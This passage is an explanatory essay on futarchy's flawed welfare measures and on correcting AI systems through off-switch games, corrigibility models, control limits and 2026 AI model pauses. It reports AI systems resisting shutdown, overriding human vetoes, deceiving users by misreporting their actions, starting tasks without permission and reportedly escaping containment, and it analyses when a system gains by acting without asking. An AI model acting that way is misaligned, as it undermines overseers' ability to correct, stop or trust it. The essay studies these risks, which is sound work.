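2. Someone pays a fee to propose a law.
3. Two markets open, and in both of them people trade a share that will eventually pay out in proportion to measured welfare. Trades in the *adoption market* count only if the proposal becomes law, and trades in the *rejection market* count only if it does not. The exchange cancels all trades in the other market and returns the money.
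4. If the price in the adoption market is clearly higher, the proposal becomes law immediately.

Suppose the proposal would allow mining in a river valley. Each share pays $1 for every point on a welfare index that runs from 0 to 100. A trader thinks the index will reach 62 if the law passes, but shares in the adoption market cost $59, so she buys one. If the law passes and she is right, she gains $3. If it fails, she gets her $59 back, so she only has to consider what would happen if the law passed. Traders who agree with her push the price to $62. The price in the rejection market settles at $60, so the law passes.

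### When the measure omits a harm

Now suppose the mine would poison the river's wildlife, which people value but the index omits. Counting this harm would lower welfare by 5 points.

| | If the law passes | If the law fails | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare index, as the traders forecast it | 62 | 60 | Pass the law |
| Welfare with the wildlife included | 57 | 60 | Reject the law |

The traders' forecast is accurate, but the law still does harm. A biologist who knew about the wildlife could not profit by pushing the price down. If she sold a share in the adoption market for $58, she would owe $62 when the agencies published the index, and lose $4.

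Better forecasting can make such errors more harmful. Suppose people propose 100 laws, each of which would raise the index by 2 points. Eighty would each raise true welfare by 2 points too, but the other 20 would each lower it by 12 because they cause harms the index omits. If the markets forecast badly and only 60% of each kind are approved, true welfare falls by 48 points in total. If the markets forecast well and 90% are approved, it falls by 72. If each harmful law lowered true welfare by only 5 points, the total would rise by 36 points with the less accurate markets and by 54 with the more accurate ones. Accuracy therefore helps only if the proposed laws that raise the index also raise true welfare on balance.

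The proposals may get worse over time. In one set of rules that Hanson sketches, a proposer pays $100,000 and receives $1 million if the law passes, so submitting any proposal with more than a 10% chance of passing is profitable on average. This rewards people for finding laws that raise the index, even by sacrificing something it leaves out.

The rejection price reflects the chance that the same law will pass later, when people know more. Traders therefore account for quasi-option value, but only for things the index measures. News about the river's wildlife, which the index omits, would not move either price.

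### Hanson's defence of the measure

Hanson accepts that traders would approve policies that increase the error in the measure as well as policies that increase welfare. He replies that firms manage the same problem when they set targets for salespeople and plant managers, and that anyone who learns from a crude welfare measure runs a similar risk. He argues that an economist who recommends policies because statistics suggest they raise GDP should be equally willing to accept a market's forecast that they will raise it.

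Hanson assumes that people can tell rich, happy nations from poor, miserable ones after the fact. GDP is probably good enough to distinguish Sweden from Ethiopia, which is his example. But a measure that can do this can still fail in futarchy, because the markets would use it to choose between two futures for the same country that may differ by a few points, and people would have searched for policies that score well on it.

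Hanson's main remedy is to include in the welfare measure every factor that contributes substantially to welfare, even if agencies can measure it only roughly. For example, several independent commissions could rank the beauty of city centres, and the measure could use the median ranking. Teachers paid by a few measurable results may neglect everything else and dislike having their pay depend on luck. Hanson argues that these problems do not arise with traders, because they make no hidden effort and care little about risk.

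This works well for random errors. If the agencies scored the river's wildlife up to 10 points too high or too low, with errors that averaged zero, traders would still expect the mine to lower the score by 5 points, and the adoption price would still be $57. It does not help if the policy affects the error, as it would if the mining company supplied the inspectors with their samples. Representatives also cannot include a factor that nobody has thought of.

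They also have to decide how to combine the factors. One of Hanson's simpler measures adds up the square root of each group's GDP. If the groups are the same size, this ranks outcomes the same way as a power mean with q = ½. A small change in that exponent could change which laws pass.

Sunil Suri thought that futarchy would build Goodhart's law into government. In *Response to Suri Re Futarchy*, Hanson replies that politicians already pursue votes, a measure that people try to game, and that every system has some measure that determines who and what wins.

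He is right that existing government doesn't escape the problem, but voters, unlike an index, can punish a government for a poisoned river even if nobody listed rivers in advance. Elections are slow and imprecise, however, and two of them failed to stop Robodebt. Under futarchy, voters could still elect representatives who promised to add wildlife to the index, but the mine might open before they did so.

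### A veto based on next year's measure

Hanson worries that representatives might take too long to correct what he calls a bug in the welfare function, and that some of the resulting decisions would be hard to undo. He adds another market, in which people bet on welfare as representatives will define it later, such as in one year. If traders clearly expect a proposed law to reduce welfare under that later definition, it does not pass.

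In the mining example, suppose traders see a 70% chance that representatives will add wildlife to the index within a year. The expected index under next year's definition is then 62 − 0.7 × 5 = 58.5 if the law passes and 60 if it fails, so the market vetoes the law. The market would veto it whenever the chance of correction was above 40%, or somewhat higher if the rules required a clear difference between the two estimates.

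Unlike an ordinary review, the veto can stop an irreversible mistake before anyone has corrected the measure. It also gives the biologist a way to profit from what she knows, if she can persuade representatives that wildlife matters. But if the harm will take ten years to appear, representatives may well leave the definition unchanged for the first year, and the traders will expect them to. Hanson notes that the veto would also give more influence to representatives who know privately how the definition is about to change.

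### Letting juries test the measure

A footnote to *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* describes another approach, which Hanson credits to Peter McCluskey. In it, representatives do not choose the welfare measure directly.

1. Representatives decide what kinds of hypothetical choices to use as tests, and how often each kind should come up. Each test is a choice between two possible outcomes for the nation.
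2. Private groups propose welfare measures.
3. Traders bet on how often each measure will choose the wrong outcome. The official measure at any time is the one they expect to err least.
4. Later, juries or the legislature judge a random sample of the choices, and their verdicts settle the bets.

Suppose traders expect the current index, which omits wildlife, to differ from juries' decisions on 12% of the test choices. A conservation group proposes an index that includes wildlife, and traders expect it to differ on only 9%. The new index becomes official without an election. The biologist could now earn money by betting on the new index before other traders noticed the omission.

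This has an advantage over a scheduled review for correcting an objective between elections, because a correction can begin as soon as somebody spots an error. The juries also provide evidence from outside the measure, because jurors judge by their own values. This works only if the test choices describe what is at stake. Jurors cannot object to a loss of wildlife, for example, if the descriptions never mention it.

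An error rate also counts all mistakes equally. Suppose one index makes five mistakes in every 100 choices, each lowering welfare by 1 point, and another makes a single mistake that lowers it by 1,000. The second index would become official because it made fewer mistakes. Representatives could ask jurors to rate how bad each mistake was and have traders bet on the total welfare loss, although jurors may find that harder than picking the better outcome.

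Whoever chooses the mix of tests also has considerable power over the objective. If only one choice in 1,000 involves wildlife, adding wildlife to the index can reduce the error rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. A rival index with slightly better weights on leisure could easily reduce errors by more.

Hanson describes a similar method in *Ways to Choose A Futarchy Welfare Measure*. Officials would repeatedly show a random citizen two packages of measured quantities, ask which the citizen prefers, and fit a function to the answers. Reward models in machine learning are trained in much the same way, and the function could fail as they do in the unusual cases that optimisation produces. Hanson suggests favouring the comparisons that would add the most new information, which would help if officials could anticipate where new policies would lead.

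He also mentions a proposal by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, in which each citizen reports once a year, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well their life has gone, and the sum of the reports is the welfare measure. This measure can reflect harms that nobody listed, but only once citizens feel them, and it has the same drawbacks as other life-satisfaction scores.

Each bet refers to the definition in force when the traders made it, so every change to the measure adds a new kind of share, and agencies have to keep measuring by the old definitions until those bets are settled. Hanson sees this as a reason to limit how often the official measure changes. Correcting the measure also cannot undo permanent harm that laws have already caused, so the jury test would still need a veto or a hold point alongside it.

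### Whether values and beliefs separate

The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that values and beliefs can be separated as easily as futarchy requires. A representative who sets the weight on river quality must rely on beliefs about what polluted rivers do to people. Another may want a heavy weight on equality because she believes that unequal societies are violent. If the measure already includes violent crime, treating equality as an end rather than a means to less violence will count the same harm twice. People may also discover what they value only after seeing a policy's effects.

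Representatives could even mix the two on purpose. Hanson points out that they could get a road built by adding a term to the welfare measure that is large if the road exists and zero if it doesn't, because traders would then have to forecast that the road would raise the measure. He would let courts strike out such terms, and says that at worst futarchy would turn back into something like ordinary democracy. Courts would find it harder to identify a more general term chosen for the same reason, such as kilometres of road per person.

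Futarchy would also remove some common-sense checks. At present a bill has to get past officials, ministers and legislators, any of whom can object that its result would be absurd, without having to prove a formula wrong. Under Hanson's basic rule, a clear difference in market prices is enough to pass the bill. Hanson would still let courts reject laws that violate a bill of rights, and the welfare measure could give such violations a large negative weight, but these safeguards would protect the river only if someone had a right to it.

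### Conditional and causal forecasts

A government could restore those barriers by treating the prices as advice and giving a minister the final decision, but that would make the prices harder to interpret. Suppose the mining law would lower the index by 1 point in any economy, and the minister has private information about the economy. She will pass the law only if she knows the economy will be strong. Without the law, the index would be 66 in a strong economy and 54 in a weak one. Traders would then value a share at $65 if the law passes and $54 if it fails, so a law that lowers the index would seem to raise it by 11 points.

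Hanson accepts that this can happen when the people who make the decision know more than the traders. He proposes having those people trade too, or letting the prices decide, within a short and clearly stated period. In his reply to Suri, he says that traders don't need to work out what causes what, because a decision maker only has to pick the option with the best expected result. *futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* rejects this, arguing that no system of payouts can both reward traders for causal knowledge and let anyone act on it. This dispute is about the quality of the forecasts, and the welfare index would still omit the wildlife even if Hanson were right.

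### What trials show about the choice of measure

Hanson wrote in *My Best Idea* (2026) that organisations have rarely agreed to try his markets, because their decisions are usually political, but that some trials have begun in the last few years. Many involve online groups that manage cryptocurrency projects by a vote of their token holders. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) warns that a handful of people may set the values built into such a market, even if the members approve it in a routine vote.

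Optimism, which runs a family of blockchain networks, tested futarchy from March to June 2025. According to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, traders and an expert council each chose five of 22 projects to receive a grant. The measure was growth over 84 days in *total value locked*, the dollar value of what users had deposited. Deposits in the traders' five projects grew by about $32.5 million more than those in the council's, but most of the difference came from one project that the council had ranked sixth.

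The traders expected their five projects to gain about $239 million in total, but according to one participant the projects gained about $31 million. The traders were using play money, so they lost no real money on bad forecasts. They forecast a gain of $59 million for their first choice, Rocket Pool, which stayed at zero. People seem to have confused wider use of Rocket Pool's token with deposits in its own system, and only the deposits counted.

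A more basic fault was that the measure ignored how much each project would grow without a grant. Traders forecast growth with a grant, and the projects with the highest forecasts won. Suppose project A would gain $50 million with a grant and $48 million without one, while project B would gain $30 million with a grant and $10 million without. Optimism's rule funds A, although the grant would add $20 million to B's growth and only $2 million to A's. One participant worried, in *Experimenting with Futarchy for Optimism Grant Allocation Decisions*, that the contest favoured mature projects that least needed the money. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* found that the apparent effect of the grants was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for each project's earlier growth.

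The Uniswap Foundation, which funds work on a cryptocurrency exchange, corrected this fault in a five-day trial that July. Geer (2025) reports that 29 people traded more than $70,000 on the future deposits of four lending projects. Each project had one price for its deposits if it received a $100,000 grant and another if it did not. The grant went to Morpho, which had the largest difference between its two prices. Morpho's deposits later averaged $207 million, 11.8% more than expected. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the grant, so that result does not show whether traders judged the grant's effect correctly. Morpho put the grant into a rewards campaign. If users deposited money for the rewards and withdrew it when the campaign ended, the measure would still have counted their deposits as a success. Geer says future trials need stronger protection against bias from insiders.

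MetaDAO, another cryptocurrency group, uses a token's price as its welfare measure. Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* calls this a rough proxy for a company's welfare, useful only for decisions important enough to move the price. Using the price avoids arguments about weights and gives traders a quick result, but it counts harm to outsiders only if the harm affects the token. MetaDAO has also kept a common-sense barrier, as any three of six key holders can remove or cancel proposals in some circumstances, according to Blockworks.

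A trial on Filecoin, a data-storage network, came closer to McCluskey's idea because a later human judgement settled the bets. *Resolving the Filecoin RetroPGF Round 2 Prediction Markets* describes markets on which projects would end up in the top and bottom tenth of a funding round. Traders did not need a formula for a project's value, but the prices would have reflected any fault in how the funders judged projects.

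When a lot of money depends on a measure in an ordinary betting market, bettors may try to manipulate it. Techdirt's *Prediction Markets Promised Better Information* (2026) connects this problem with Goodhart's law. The Nation's *How Prediction Markets Are Taking Control of Everything* reports that in March 2026 gamblers pressed an Israeli journalist to change his report of an Iranian missile strike because the report affected whether they won. One gambler, who had staked $900,000, threatened to kill him.

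A welfare index that settled bets on national laws could attract similar pressure. Hanson suggests having several agencies measure welfare separately and using the median as the official figure. If each of three agencies had an independent 10% chance of giving in, the chance that at least two did would be 2.8%. Using the median protects the published figure against bribery and threats, but it would not correct a flawed index, because all three agencies would be measuring the same one.

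## Correcting AI systems between training runs

Under futarchy, a flawed welfare index stays in force until representatives or juries replace it. Similarly, an AI system trained with a faulty reward model keeps the behavior it learned until someone retrains it, even after the developer finds the fault. In the meantime, the developer can stop the system or change the conditions under which it runs.

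### What a developer can change without retraining

Suppose a benefits office uses an AI system that answers claimants' questions, decides simple claims and can suspend payments. Its developer rewarded it for detecting fraud without accounting for hardship, so it suspends too many payments. The table lists five possible responses, roughly from fastest to slowest.

| Change | What it repairs | What it leaves |
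|---|---|---|
| Stop the system | It makes no more wrong decisions | A growing queue of claims, and tasks abandoned halfway |
| Return to an earlier version | Faults that came with the latest version | Faults that both versions share |
| Restrict its tools | It can no longer suspend payments | Bad advice to claimants, and bad recommendations to staff |
| Change its instructions | Behaviour that the system can adjust when told to | Cases the instructions do not mention, and habits too strong for them to override |
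| Require human approval for some actions | Wrong suspensions that caseworkers notice | Actions that need no approval, and errors that caseworkers miss |

None of these changes undoes the harm from past decisions, such as rent a claimant has already missed. Staff have to review those decisions to correct them, which they can do only if the office kept a record of what the system did. The changes also leave the reward the same, so the fault may return if the developer uses that reward in the next training run.

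The order in the table is a rough guide. When OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update, for example, staff changed the model's instructions before they restored the earlier version. Human approval is usually slowest because an office has to find people to do the checks. If the system makes 1,000 decisions a day, 50 of them suspend a payment, and each check takes 20 minutes, the office needs just over two full-time caseworkers to check the suspensions. Checking every decision would take more than 40.

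Instructions work only through what the model has learned, so they are least reliable when its training is at fault. The software around the model enforces limits on tools, so these limits can hold even if the model has learned the wrong goal. All five changes require control of the running system, which a developer lacks when others run copies of its published weights.

### The off-switch game

A system that plans ahead may have a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it can earn no more reward once it is off. Turner proves that, in a range of simplified mathematical environments, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions. The proof does not show that any particular product behaves this way.

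Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a system would instead do better by leaving its off-switch alone. In their model, the system's objective is to maximise a person's utility, but it is uncertain how much utility, U, an action would bring her. It has three options:

1. It can act at once, which yields U.
2. It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
3. It can propose the action and wait. This yields U if the person approves and 0 if she switches the system off.

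A person who knows U and chooses rationally will veto the action only when U is negative. Waiting therefore yields whichever is larger, U or 0, and the system gains

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

by letting her decide, where E means the average over the system's uncertainty. Suppose U is 10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once yields 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average, while deferring yields 0.7 × 10 = 7, so the gain is 6. If the system is certain that U is 10, both options yield 10 and the gain is 0.

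The quasi-option value of the wild valley has the same form, with the biologists' report in place of the person's answer. The planner gave up farm income while she waited, whereas asking doesn't lower the payoff in the off-switch game. If asking lowered it by more than 6, the system in the example would do better to act at once.

### When the person makes mistakes

A system that is certain whether an action is good gains nothing by deferring to a perfect judge, so it loses by deferring to anyone who might make a mistake. The table uses the same payoffs of 10 and −20 and varies how confident the system is that the action is good. The last column assumes that the person is wrong equally often about good and bad actions.

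| System's confidence that U is 10 | Acting at once | Deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate above which the system does better not to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume instead that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the system's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from deferring is

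σ² × S − |μ| × C

Here S is how much the chance of approval rises, on average, for each extra unit of U, and C is the chance that the person overrules what the system would otherwise have done. If she presses the switch at random, S is zero, and the system gains nothing by waiting for her. This can be the right result, as in one of the paper's examples, where a self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Nobody would want the car to offer the toddler an off-switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

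A system that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants makes worse choices, although the formula might suggest that developers should make their systems as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a system produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty did more damage when the system had more actions to choose from.

A person can also veto the wrong action because she lacks information that the system has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives the example of an assistant with file-deletion code written for either the old or the new version of a person's operating system. Only the assistant knows which version the code is for, and only the person knows which version she has. The four combinations are equally likely. Suppose old code yields 3 on the old version and −2 on the new one, while new code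 yields 5 on the new version and −5 on the old one, which it crashes. All of these payoffs except the −5 are invented.

| What the assistant does | Average result |
|---|---|
| Always asks, without saying which code it has | 0.75 |
| Runs old code without asking, and asks about new code | 1.5 |
| Always asks, and says which code it has | 2 |

The assistant does best by deferring if it can describe the code, but if it cannot, it does better by sometimes acting without permission, even though the person is rational. An off-switch is therefore much less useful when the person using it does not know what the system is about to do.

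### Listening without deferring

Neth's *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) argues that an AI's uncertainty about people's preferences does not guarantee that it will defer to them. In one example, an AI assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 40.5 (0.9 × 45) if Alice answers accurately, because she would refuse a booking with negative value. But she might misspeak, deceive herself or have a strategic reason to hide what she wants. If her answer misrepresents her preference more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better to book without asking.

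Neth also distinguishes deferring to a person from learning from them. If Alice's answers are wrong 2% of the time, deferring to her is worth about 39.7. Hearing her answer but being free to ignore it is worth 40, because Rob would book the hotel whatever she said. Such a system would listen to a veto and then override it. The department that ran Robodebt had the opposite fault of deferring without learning, since it gave way in the individual cases it lost but kept using the method the tribunal had rejected.

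One reply is that an assistant with good evidence about Alice should sometimes overrule a mistaken answer. Neth accepts this if the assistant's initial beliefs about her are reasonable. But the off-switch game was meant to spare developers from specifying people's values exactly. If deference depends on the assistant's initial beliefs, developers have to get those beliefs right instead, which is probably just as hard.

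The argument also assumes that a system will always value free information. Some decision rules that give extra weight to the worst outcome can favour avoiding information, because evidence can mislead. A developer who chose such a rule out of caution might make the system harder to correct.

Neth acknowledges that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to the calculations in the off-switch game, so his criticism applies to a proposed design for future systems. The criticism matters most for irreversible actions. In an example he takes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a system has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the system is confident enough in the plan, it will go ahead without asking, and vetoing the plan afterwards will not restore the sky's color.

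### When the reward is wrong

In the off-switch game, the system is uncertain about U but correctly understands that its task is to maximise it. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, removes that assumption. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game, in which a system learns a person's objective by observing her.)

A system chooses between a safe action that yields 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to yield 2 or −50. The system doesn't know which the risky action will yield, but a person does, and she recommends an action. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error in the reward function. A system with this error scores the risky action at 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever she recommends.

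A system with the correct reward follows the person's advice and earns 1.5 on average. A faulty one averages (2 − 50) / 2 = −24. With a 10% chance that the system is faulty, the overall average is 0.9 × 1.5 − 0.1 × 24 = −1.05, so the person would be better off without it. Giving the system the option to shut down when told to does not help, because the faulty version calculates a higher expected reward for carrying on.

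The planner whose formula omitted medicinal plants had the same problem, because the omission also removed her reason to wait for the report that would have exposed it. Uncertainty about values protects people only if the system assigns some probability to the correct values.

Carey then supposes that the developer has hard-coded the system to obey a shutdown order. The person can now recommend the safe action every time and order a shutdown if the system ignores her. This strategy yields 1 from a sound system and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. The protection fails if a faulty system can take the risky action without passing through a state in which the shutdown order works.

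Changing the reward to encourage shutdown creates other problems. If the reward for shutting down is too large, even a sound system will shut itself down and do nothing useful. If it exactly matches what the system would have earned by continuing, the system becomes indifferent, and even a trivial advantage in avoiding shutdown can lead it to do so. Carey recommends a small, separate shutdown module that developers can verify rigorously and that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. The system must also have no incentive to remove the module, and Carey leaves open how to achieve that.

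### Correction while the way back is open

Even a perfect off-switch leaves the world in the state it was in when somebody used it. Turner calculates how much a system can lose before correction if it can still return to where it started. Suppose the supervisor corrects it after time t, and it can then certainly get back to its starting state within a further time k. Turner measures the loss as a share of the difference between the best and worst results that were possible at the start. This share is at most

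1 − γ^(t + k)

where γ is the discount factor for one period. At the standard British discount rate of 3.5% a year, γ is 1/1.035. If the supervisor takes one year to correct the system and the return takes four, the loss is at most 16%. If the return takes 29 years, the limit rises to 64%. A year saved in noticing the error lowers the limit as much as a year saved in repairing the damage.

The result gives no protection if the system cannot return. Turner describes a case in which the first move is irreversible and people might turn out to prefer either branch. Whichever branch the system takes, it may incur the largest possible loss, even if the supervisor can replace its objective immediately afterwards. The result also assumes that the supervisor has complete control over how the system behaves after correction, an assumption Turner calls unrealistic.

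Turner tested a related idea on two small grids. One system pursued a flawed reward, and another pursued the same reward with his penalty for changing its ability to achieve other goals. After 10 of 20 steps, he scored how well each could still pursue a goal it had not seen before. On a grid where the system could irreversibly push a crate into a corner, the penalised system did better for 780 of 1,000 random goals. On a grid where it could bump into a person, it did better for only 493, and he is unsure why the results differed.

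This is a reason for the benefits office to require approval for suspensions that could cause claimants to lose their homes, while letting the system send routine letters that staff can correct later. The office then needs far fewer reviewers than if it checked everything.

### Limits on a system that may be misaligned

The changes described so far are easiest to justify after someone has found a fault. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) studies how to use an AI system when nobody knows whether it shares the designer's objective. In the paper, the designer can limit what data the system sees and fix how many people in each group it selects for treatment, and neither limit requires anyone to understand the system's reasoning.

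In the main example, treatment helps four-ninths of patients and harms the rest. Each patient helped counts as +1 and each patient harmed as −1. The designer gives a weight of 5/8 to the worst case, in which the system chooses patients to do as much harm as possible, and 3/8 to the best case. For 900 patients, the results are as follows.

| Policy | Number treated | Best case | Worst case | Weighted result |
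|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Give the system unlimited data | 400 | +400 | −400 | −100 |
| Limit the data | 150 | +150 | −50 | +25 |

In the last row, the designer coarsens or removes data so that the system cannot identify any set of patients whose chance of benefit is below one-third. Even a hostile system must therefore help at least 50 of the 150 patients it selects. The data can still identify patients who are certain to benefit, so a well-aligned system can help all 150. For a group that treatment usually helps, the designer instead limits how surely the data can identify the patients who would benefit.

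The designer also has to decide which groups to entrust to the system. Suppose treatment helps 4/9 of the youngest patients, 7/10 of the middle-aged and 1/10 of the oldest. Without the system, she would treat all the middle-aged patients and none of the others. Perfect selection would improve on that by 44 points per 100 patients in the youngest group, 30 in the middle-aged group and 10 in the oldest. As she becomes more cautious, she gives up the smallest potential gains first, withdrawing the system from the oldest group, then the middle-aged and then the youngest.

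The model assumes that the designer knows how often treatment works in each group, which hospitals may know from past trials, and can control how informative the data are, which hospitals would find difficult. The limits in the model also would not correct an error in the designer's own objective. If the benefit were relief from a mild rash and the harm were death, counting them equally would be badly wrong, but a system perfectly aligned with that objective would still do so.

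### Pauses and a shelved model in 2026

In 2026 AI developers also held back systems before release. The table separates security concerns, such as whether a model could break into other computers, from signs that a model was pursuing the wrong objective.

| Decision | Main concern | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| February: Anthropic withdraws a commitment to pause | Losing control of a powerful model, for whatever reason | Its executives called in September for developers to slow down |
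| August: OpenAI pauses some training | Mainly security | It restarted its largest run on 28 August but still held back some smaller ones |
| September: OpenAI halts training of some advanced models | Security | The halt was in force at the end of the month |
| September: OpenAI cancels the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Honesty and staying within permission, so possibly a wrong objective | It plans to reuse the model's base |

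The August pause came after two OpenAI models escaped containment in July, reached the open internet and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. In its August statement, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It used the time to strengthen its research environments, test them for weaknesses and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold longer.

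Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* also links the pause to concern about the hacking ability of a forthcoming model called Astra. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level in OpenAI's safety framework.

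OpenAI later said it had restarted the large run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. It also said it had strengthened its alignment training, so the pause was not purely about security. But better isolation and monitoring do not change which behaviour is rewarded, so a pause helps to correct a wrong objective only if the developer uses some of it to examine that objective.

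OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra in September and planned to release its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September news came that it had cancelled the release. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report, the new model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing long tasks without help, but it deceived users more often than the previous version, for example by misreporting which actions it had taken. It also started tasks without permission and tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, also lists honesty among the tests the model failed.

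Such behaviour could result from a mislearned goal, or from a reward that gave credit for reporting a task as finished without checking whether it was. The published accounts do not establish the cause, which OpenAI plans to investigate, according to InfoCity. The false reports also make correction harder, because a person who doesn't know what a system has done cannot judge when to stop it or which actions to reverse.

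OpenAI also expects to use the model's base for more reinforcement learning and for new models in the GPT-6 series. The simulations by Wolf and colleagues suggest that, if the base already has the habits that failed the tests, further training may not remove them.

The decision suggests that OpenAI has become more willing to act on such warnings since 2025, when it released the GPT-4o update despite its testers' unease. The same decision would have been more expensive for a company with only one new model to sell. Israel National News reports that OpenAI had introduced two other GPT-6 models the week before and said that more would follow soon.

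Anthropic had made a broader commitment to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but it withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It cited what would happen if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on. That is a serious objection, since a lone pause could leave the lead to a less careful competitor. But the withdrawal also shows the weakness of a hold point that a company sets for itself, because the company can remove it when stopping would put it behind competitors. In September, Anthropic's executives called for developers in general to slow down, and OpenAI's chief executive endorsed the call. This would meet the objection only if competitors actually slowed down.

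### Who outside the company can require a correction

OpenAI voluntarily told the US government about its August delay, as a White House official confirmed to Axios. Some public authorities can demand more than information.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that provide general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. It can then ask the company to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models that were on the market before August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

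These powers mainly concern models on the EU market, so they are better suited to correcting a faulty model after release than during training. The Commission can also use them only if there is a breach of the Act or a serious risk to people across the EU. A model that is slightly wrong about what its users value may not meet either condition.

American states rely more on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety procedures and report critical incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, but the Act does not let officials order a developer to stop a model. An earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to have annual independent audits and be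 able to shut a model down completely.

An audit requirement can work as a hold point even without a power to stop the system directly. Since 2023 New York City has barred employers from using automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results, but the rule sets no passing score, so a tool that performs badly can still meet it, although other laws against discrimination apply. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, so it would not reveal that the tool had been choosing the wrong people from every group.

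Some members of Congress want stronger powers. An article published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu discusses a proposed AI Kill Switch Act as one response to the recent security incidents. A legal power to order a shutdown would help when a company refuses to act, but officials would still need evidence of a problem, and much of that evidence would be in the company's records. The Ombudsman who cleared Robodebt had a similar problem because he relied on the departments he was investigating.
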